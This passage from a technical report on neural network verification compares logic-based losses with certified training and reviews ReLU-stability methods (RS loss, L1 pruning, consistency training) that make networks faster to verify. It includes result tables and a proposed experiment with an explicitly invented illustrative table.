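For example, suppose the margins are x + 0.1 and 0.1 − x, with x in [−1, 1]. At least one of them is always 0.1 or more, so the "or" is true everywhere. But each margin falls to −0.9 somewhere, so the rule gives −0.9. Splitting the region at x = 0 solves this, because the first alternative holds on the right half and the second on the left. ACAS Xu's property 2 could have the same problem if different turns outscore "clear of conflict" in different parts of the box. Splitting is practical with five inputs but rarely with 784 pixels.

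Linear bounds can also avoid this problem. The maximum of a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a), so it can be added to the network. In the example, b − a = −2x, and the lower line for the ReLU with α = 1/2 is −x. Adding a = x + 0.1 gives exactly 0.1, the right answer, without any splitting. This doesn't help IBP, which doesn't track that both parts depend on the same x.

For "not", the lower bound on the negated formula's margin is minus the upper bound on the original formula's margin. Together these rules cover any formula built from comparisons, "and", "or" and "not", so certified training can in principle be used for properties other than robustness.

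A differentiable logic can also be applied to proved bounds. DL2 combines violations using sums and products, which never decrease when the violation of one part increases. Replacing each violation with its proved upper bound therefore gives an upper bound on the whole DL2 loss, and if that bound is zero, the property holds everywhere in the region. The same substitution works for QLL, although its soft "or" can be negative for a false formula. The choice of logic is thus separate from the choice between attacks and bounds. ART, the method that produced proofs for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, combines a loss of this kind with bounds. The experiments on DL2, the fuzzy logics, STL and QLL all used attacks or sampled points.

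### Work on general properties

Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, had more than robustness in mind from the start. Their method covers any requirement of the form

$$c^{T} f(x) + d \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the region},$$

such as never preferring an unsafe label to a safe one. Finding the worst violation exactly would mean respecting the equation of every layer. They allow the equations to fail and add a penalty for each failure, weighted by multipliers. For the network's real values the penalties are zero, so the relaxed maximum is never below the true one, whatever the multipliers are. A second network learns to choose multipliers that make the bound tight. Its mistakes can loosen the bound but can't make it wrong, and if it always chooses zero, the result is plain interval bounding.

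Each requirement is a single linear inequality. Several can be joined with "and" but not with "or". Dvijotham and colleagues tested only robustness and left complex specifications to future work.

The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues goes further. It explains how to train controllers on bounds from alpha-beta-CROWN, whose calculations are differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the weights through them. Training keeps a list of boxes that together cover the region and minimises the average of

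$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-\text{lower bound on the margin})$$

over the list. A box with a positive bound adds nothing. If training can't make the bound positive for some box, the method splits that box in two. The tutorial also recommends keeping a loss at counterexamples as an additional safeguard.

Formulas in this setting mix "and" with "or". To prove that a controller is stable, engineers look for an "energy" function V that is zero at the target state and falls at every step. They must verify that, for each state in a box, either V falls by a fixed fraction and the next state stays in the box, or V is at least some level ρ, which means the state is outside the certified zone.

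This brings back the false-premise shortcut. A network that learns V can satisfy the condition more easily by raising V until very few states remain inside the zone. The bound would not penalize this, and the verifier would not reject it. The size of the certified zone therefore matters as much as accuracy does for a classifier, and a proof means little if the zone is very small.

Li and colleagues compared training methods on a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. A model trained on bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples, but this doesn't establish how many more properties a verifier would prove within a fixed time.

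### Comparing logic losses with certified training

Cordeiro and colleagues call differentiable logics the weakest form of property-based training. They say IBP and certified training give stronger guarantees but are limited in the properties they can express. The difference in guarantees follows from the two training objectives. Experiments are needed to show whether it leads to more proofs on a given network, and the existing evidence is indirect.

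None of the logic-loss studies described in this report includes a network trained on IBP or CROWN-IBP bounds, and neither CTBench nor the 2026 work on certified training includes a logic loss. The closest to a direct test is the ACAS Xu experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which a loss that worked when computed on bounds mostly failed when computed at single points. But those points didn't come from a gradient attack, and the loss didn't reward a margin, so the result may not carry over to QLL.

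Published percentages from the two literatures can't be compared directly because almost everything else differs between them. Flinkow and colleagues verified tiny networks with Marabou, allowed 30 seconds per region, and averaged over five seeds. The certified-training figures come from much larger, extensively tuned networks and faster verifiers that ran for up to 1,000 seconds. The properties also differ. QLL's 99.0% is for strong classification robustness, which sets a threshold on one logit. A network can meet that threshold while misclassifying the image, so the 99.0% isn't meaningfully better than IBP's 93.80% on digits.

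The finished networks can be compared at radius 0.2, because a proof for a box of radius 0.3 also covers the smaller box around the same image. The IBP network in CTBench therefore satisfies classification robustness at 0.2 for at least 93.80% of the digits. For the QLL networks trained at 0.2, Marabou proved 46.0%, and an attack found counterexamples for all but 67.8%, so no verifier could prove more than that. Assuming both groups scaled pixels from 0 to 1, the IBP network is more robust, but it is also larger, and this comparison doesn't separate the effect of its size from the effect of training on bounds.

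In the "attack only" rows for the same property, verification of the CNN7 networks timed out on all ten images. At p = 1, QLL training differs from adversarial training only in its weighting and its separate term for the clean image, and neither rewards tight bounds. A CNN7 network trained with QLL would therefore probably not be much easier to verify. On tiny networks, a verifier can make up for loose bounds by splitting, which is probably why QLL could reach 46.0%. Similarly, in 2018 Dvijotham and colleagues got useful proofs for adversarially trained networks only after switching to smaller, fully connected ones.

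There is much less evidence for properties that contain an "or" or involve groups of classes, such as clothing and footwear. The clothing rule is an "and" of comparisons once the label is fixed, so IBP could handle it without modification, though QLL's 97.4% would be hard to match. A fair test could reuse the small networks, the data, the property and Marabou's time limit from the 2026 experiments. It could compare four versions of training, using either cross-entropy or a logic loss, each computed either at an attack point or on IBP bounds. Each version would need its own search for good settings, because CROWN-IBP gained so much from one.

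## Training networks that verifiers can decide quickly

When a verifier runs out of time on a true property, one remedy is to train the network so that the verifier has fewer cases to check, usually by making fewer ReLUs unstable. Such methods have greatly increased the share of properties that verifiers can prove, but no study appears to have combined one with a logic loss.

### Counting the cases

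A network with U unstable ReLUs has up to 2^U combinations of on and off. The two-ReLU network has two unstable units, so up to four combinations, but splitting on one unit also determines whether the other is on or off, because x and −x have opposite signs.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) uses this effect in a verifier that leaves the network unchanged and searches for more units that become stable after each split. Other exact verifiers give every unstable ReLU a separate binary variable, but *SART* (2026) argues that they often need fewer.

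The three equivalent networks from the previous section also differ in how many unstable units they have:

| Network | Unstable units | Unstable according to interval bounds | Interval upper bound on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The network with the fewest unstable units has the loosest bound, so having few unstable units and having tight bounds are separate goals. In the last network, the input to the outer ReLU is never negative, but interval arithmetic gives it the range [−1, 1] and so wrongly classifies the unit as unstable.

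For larger networks, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) says the worst-case complexity of verification grows in proportion to 2^U, where U is the number of unstable units, so removing k of them divides it by 2^k. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained a digit classifier that averaged 1,518 unstable ReLUs per region, while their best version of the same network had 101. Even 101 unstable ReLUs allow about 2.5 × 10³⁰ combinations, yet the solver needed only half a second per image on average, because bounds rule out most combinations in bulk. The number of unstable units is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty.

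### Sparse weights

An L1 penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the training loss, which drives many weights to zero. Zero weights remove variables from the verifier's equations and narrow the intervals. The interval for a first-layer unit extends on either side of the unit's value at the data point by ε times the sum of the unit's absolute weights, and the L1 penalty lowers this sum.

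Weight decay, which shrinks every weight in proportion to its size, suits this purpose less well. It acts roughly like a penalty on the squares of the weights. A unit with one weight of 1 and a unit with 784 weights of 1/28 have the same sum of squares, but the second unit's interval is 28 times as wide. Shrinking a unit's weights and its added constant by the same factor doesn't stabilise it, because both ends of the interval keep their signs.

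Xiao and colleagues used an L1 penalty and two kinds of pruning. They set every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero, and they replaced ReLUs that seldom switched. A unit that was on for fewer than 10% of the training images became a constant zero, and a unit that was off for fewer than 10% became linear.

Pruning can also speed up the search for counterexamples without changing the deployed network. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) reports finding adversarial inputs faster in most cases by searching a pruned copy first. Retraining the copy to recover its accuracy generally took more time than it saved. This approach can only help disprove a property, since a proof for the copy does not apply to the original.

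### A loss for stable units

Xiao and colleagues then added a loss that rewards stability. For a ReLU whose input has lower bound l and upper bound u, their ReLU-stability loss (RS loss) is

$$-\tanh(1 + l\,u).$$

The product lu of a ReLU's lower and upper input bounds is negative when the unit is unstable and positive when both bounds have the same sign. The loss is close to 1 when this product is very negative and close to −1 when it is large and positive. The training objective includes the sum of this loss over all ReLUs, multiplied by a small weight. Because the bounds come from interval arithmetic, the loss penalises every unstable unit and also some stable ones whose bounds are too loose to show that they are stable.

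The table shows the effect of each step for networks with adversarial training. The refuted and timed-out shares follow from the limits Xiao and colleagues report. All values are percentages except time and the number of unstable ReLUs.

| Images, radius | Training | Unstable ReLUs | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Accuracy | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | Adversarial only | 1,518 | 19.0 | 4.0 | 77.0 | 99.2 | 2,970 s |
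| | + L1 penalty | 505 | 82.2 | 4.0 | 13.8 | 99.0 | 22 s |
| | + weight pruning | 503 | 89.1 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 99.0 | 12 s |
| | + ReLU pruning | 278 | 91.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 98.9 | 6.4 s |
| | + RS loss | 101 | 94.3 | 5.6 | 0.1 | 98.7 | 0.5 s |
| Digits, 0.3 | Without RS loss | 161 | 78.0 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 97.8 | 12 s |
| | With RS loss | 102 | 80.7 | 18.3 | 1.0 | 97.3 | 2.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Without RS loss | 666 | 7.1 | 66.5 | 26.4 | 50.7 | 83 s |
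| | With RS loss | 54 | 20.3 | 77.3 | 2.5 | 40.5 | 22 s |

Xiao and colleagues limited the solver to an hour per image for the network in the first row and checked only 100 images. For the other networks, they limited it to 120 seconds per image and checked the full test set.

Most of the improvement on digits came from the L1 penalty, which cut the unstable units by two thirds. Weight pruning left their number almost unchanged but halved the solver time, so it must have worked by simplifying the equations. RS loss made the solver 13 times faster, but the average time per problem, including set-up, fell only from 16 seconds to 5.5.

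On the photographs, RS loss nearly tripled the number of proofs, but accuracy fell by ten points. The property can hold only in regions where an attack fails, so it held in at most 31.3% of the regions without RS loss and at most 22.7% with it. The network trained with RS loss may therefore be less robust, even though it had more proofs.

Making ReLUs stable limits what a network can compute, because the network is linear in any region where all its ReLUs are stable. At a radius of 0.5, every box contains the uniform grey image, so a unit that is stable in every box must be on in all of them or off in all of them. A network with only such units would be linear over all the images. Controllers have the same difficulty when a property covers most of the sensor range.

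### Later stability methods

RS loss gives almost no gradient to units with wide bounds, the units that most need correcting. The slope of its tanh function is at its maximum when the bounds are −1 and 1, but falls below one millionth when they are −3 and 3.

*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) uses a penalty without this flaw. For each unstable unit, the penalty is the smaller of |l| and u, which is the distance the interval has to move for the unit to become stable. Its slope stays at 1 however wide the interval is. Another penalty, on the width of the bounds, addresses both looseness and instability.

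*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) instead uses s = u/(u − l), the slope of the line that bounds an unstable ReLU from above. Its loss is 1 − tanh(2(1 − s)²). As printed, this loss is lowest when s is near 0, so minimising it tends to switch units off rather than keep them on.

*Training for Verification* (Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, 2024) compares RS loss with two methods that edit the network directly during training. *Bias shaping* changes the constant added to a unit's input. If the interval is [−0.2, 2.2], adding 0.2 moves it to [0, 2.4], so the unit is always on. *Stable pruning* removes units whose upper bound is just above zero, such as one with the interval [−2.2, 0.2]. Both methods edit a few units at a time so that training can repair the damage. The results depend on the method used to estimate the bounds. Estimates from sampled inputs can miss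 an unstable unit, while computing the tightest bounds made training with RS loss more than five times slower.

Xu and colleagues trained each network with five random seeds and ran three verifiers with a limit of 300 seconds. RS loss raised the share of stable units by 26 percentage points in a digit network with two hidden layers and by 55 in one with six, with no loss of accuracy. In a convolutional network for photographs, most units were already stable, and the best method that kept accuracy added about one point. Across the experiments, the verifiers solved up to 5.9 times as many problems. However, the solved problems include refutations as well as proofs, and the radii for digits were only 0.012 to 0.020, so the results don't establish how many more proofs to expect at the radii used with logic losses.

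### Consistency without bounds

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, train networks without using bounds. Their method searches each box for the input that most changes the hidden units' behaviour, then adjusts the weights to reduce that change. It compares the units' inputs at the original point and the one found by the search using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

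This similarity is an imperfect measure of stability. The lists (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a similarity of 0.9998, even though the second unit has switched. The search is an attack, so it can also miss an input that would switch more units.

Liu and colleagues trained digit networks with a radius of 0.3 and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 1,000 images for up to 120 seconds each. These are the results for their largest network, which has 1.9 million parameters, at a radius of 0.2. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output probabilities.

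| Training | Stable units | Proved | Survive attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 10.0 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 99.3 |
| TRADES | 17.2 | 2.3 | 96.1 | 99.1 |
| RS loss | 4.3 | 1.5 | 96.0 | 99.3 |
| Consistency | 68.7 | 46.3 | 96.0 | 99.0 |
| RS loss and consistency | 78.9 | 88.5 | 95.7 | 98.8 |

The attack results hardly differ, but the proved share ranges from 0.2% to 88.5%. The simplest explanation is that these networks are about equally robust and differ mainly in how easy they are to verify, although attack results alone can't confirm that.

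At a radius of 0.3, consistency training kept 52.5% of the same network's units stable, but the verifier proved robustness for none of the images. Adding RS loss raised the stable share to 53.8%, and the verifier then proved robustness for 38.9% of the images. The small increase in stable units can't explain this improvement, which probably came from tighter bounds.

More stability can also lead to fewer proofs. In a smaller network, adding consistency to ordinary adversarial training raised the stable share at a radius of 0.1 from 81.5% to 97.3%, but the proved share fell from 93.0% to 81.8%. Accuracy also fell by 5.7 points, and the network withstood fewer attacks, so the property probably held in fewer regions.

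The poor results for RS loss alone may come from the set-up rather than the loss. At a radius of 0.3, Liu and colleagues obtained proofs for only 7.0% and 3.9% of images on two smaller networks, while Xiao and colleagues had reached 80.7% on digits. Xiao and colleagues also used an L1 penalty and pruning, and searched for a good weight for the loss, whereas Liu and colleagues used default settings.

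Certified training affects stability too. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) found large differences in stability between networks with ordinary, adversarial and certified training.

### True in more regions, or proved in time

As before, T is the share of regions where the property holds and P the share proved. If q is the share of the true cases that the verifier proves in time, then

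$$P = T \times q.$$

In the digit experiment at a radius of 0.1, adding the L1 penalty, pruning and RS loss let the verifier prove the property in more regions. With adversarial training alone, the share of regions where the property held was somewhere between 19% and 96%. With all the steps, the property held in about 94.3% of regions, and the verifier proved nearly all of these. The refuted share rose slightly, so the extra proofs came from regions where the verifier had previously timed out.

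Logic losses seem to work mainly by raising T, the share of cases where the property is true. The smallest possible rise in T is the proved share with the logic loss minus the baseline's proved and unknown shares combined. In the averages that Flinkow and colleagues reported in 2026, QLL at p = 5 raised T by at least 46 percentage points for classification robustness on digits, 66 on clothing and footwear, and 52 for Not-Both. When a baseline network had no proof, it was mostly because the property was false. For DL2, the smallest possible rise is at most 15 points, and on Not-Both it is zero.

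It is harder to tell whether logic losses also raise q. On classification robustness for digits, the baseline satisfied the property in none of the regions, so it has no q to compare with. For QLL, the attack results show that T is at most 67.8%, so q is at least 68%. Stability training could therefore add at most about 22 points to QLL's 46.0% without making the property true in more regions.

There is one reason to expect some effect on q. Suppose the true class's score is a linear function, w·x + b, and the property requires it to be at least τ. The largest QLL or STL loss in the box is then

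$$\tau - (w\cdot \hat x + b) + \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

The last term is an L1 penalty. Xiao and colleagues make the same observation about adversarial training of linear networks. DL2 includes this penalty only until the worst point reaches the threshold. In deep networks the connection is weaker, and adversarial training alone still left 77% of the digit regions undecided after an hour.

Flinkow and colleagues did not report how many ReLUs were unstable in the small networks of their 2026 experiments, and the set-up doesn't settle the question. If the first layer's filters moved two pixels at a time, that layer alone had roughly 700 ReLUs, far more than the 101 unstable ReLUs in Xiao and colleagues' best digit network.

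They also used weight decay, but it was probably too weak to matter. At their settings, each update shrinks a weight by one part in ten million. Over about 11,800 updates on digits, that adds up to roughly 0.1%, assuming a constant learning rate. The baseline used the same weight decay, so weight decay can't explain the differences between logics either.

### Crossing a logic loss with a stability loss

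Xiao and colleagues provide the closest existing evidence on a combined method. They trained networks with adversarial training and RS loss, which is close to combining QLL with RS loss because QLL at p = 1 is nearly the same as adversarial training for classification robustness. No comparable evidence exists for properties that contain an "or".

RS loss is computed from only the region and the network, so it works with any formula. A crossed experiment would train the same network four ways: with neither loss, with each alone, and with both. The numbers below are invented to show how to read the outcome.

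| Training | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| + stability loss | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| + logic loss | 45 | 25 | 30 |
| + both | 70 | 28 | 2 |

Here the logic loss makes the property true in more regions, raising T from at most 10% to at least 45%. The stability loss turns unknown verdicts into proofs. On its own it adds only 4 points to T, but it adds 25 when combined with the logic loss, because a verifier can't prove a false property however stable the network is. Testing the stability loss only on the baseline would therefore miss most of its benefit.

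Real results could be harder to interpret, because a logic loss can also move regions from "refuted" to "unknown" by making counterexamples harder to find. Running a strong attack on every unknown region, and then a much longer verification on a sample of them, would narrow the range for T. Researchers should also report each network's accuracy and its number of unstable units, as counted by the verifier. They should train networks with several different weights on the stability loss, so that they can compare networks of similar accuracy.

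Classification robustness on digits would be a good first test because QLL left 30% of those regions undecided. Testing the clothing and footwear property under DL2, with 36.6% undecided, would show whether a stability loss can help a weaker logic. With five seeds, 100 images and the existing 30-second limit, verifying all four versions for one property would take at most 17 hours.
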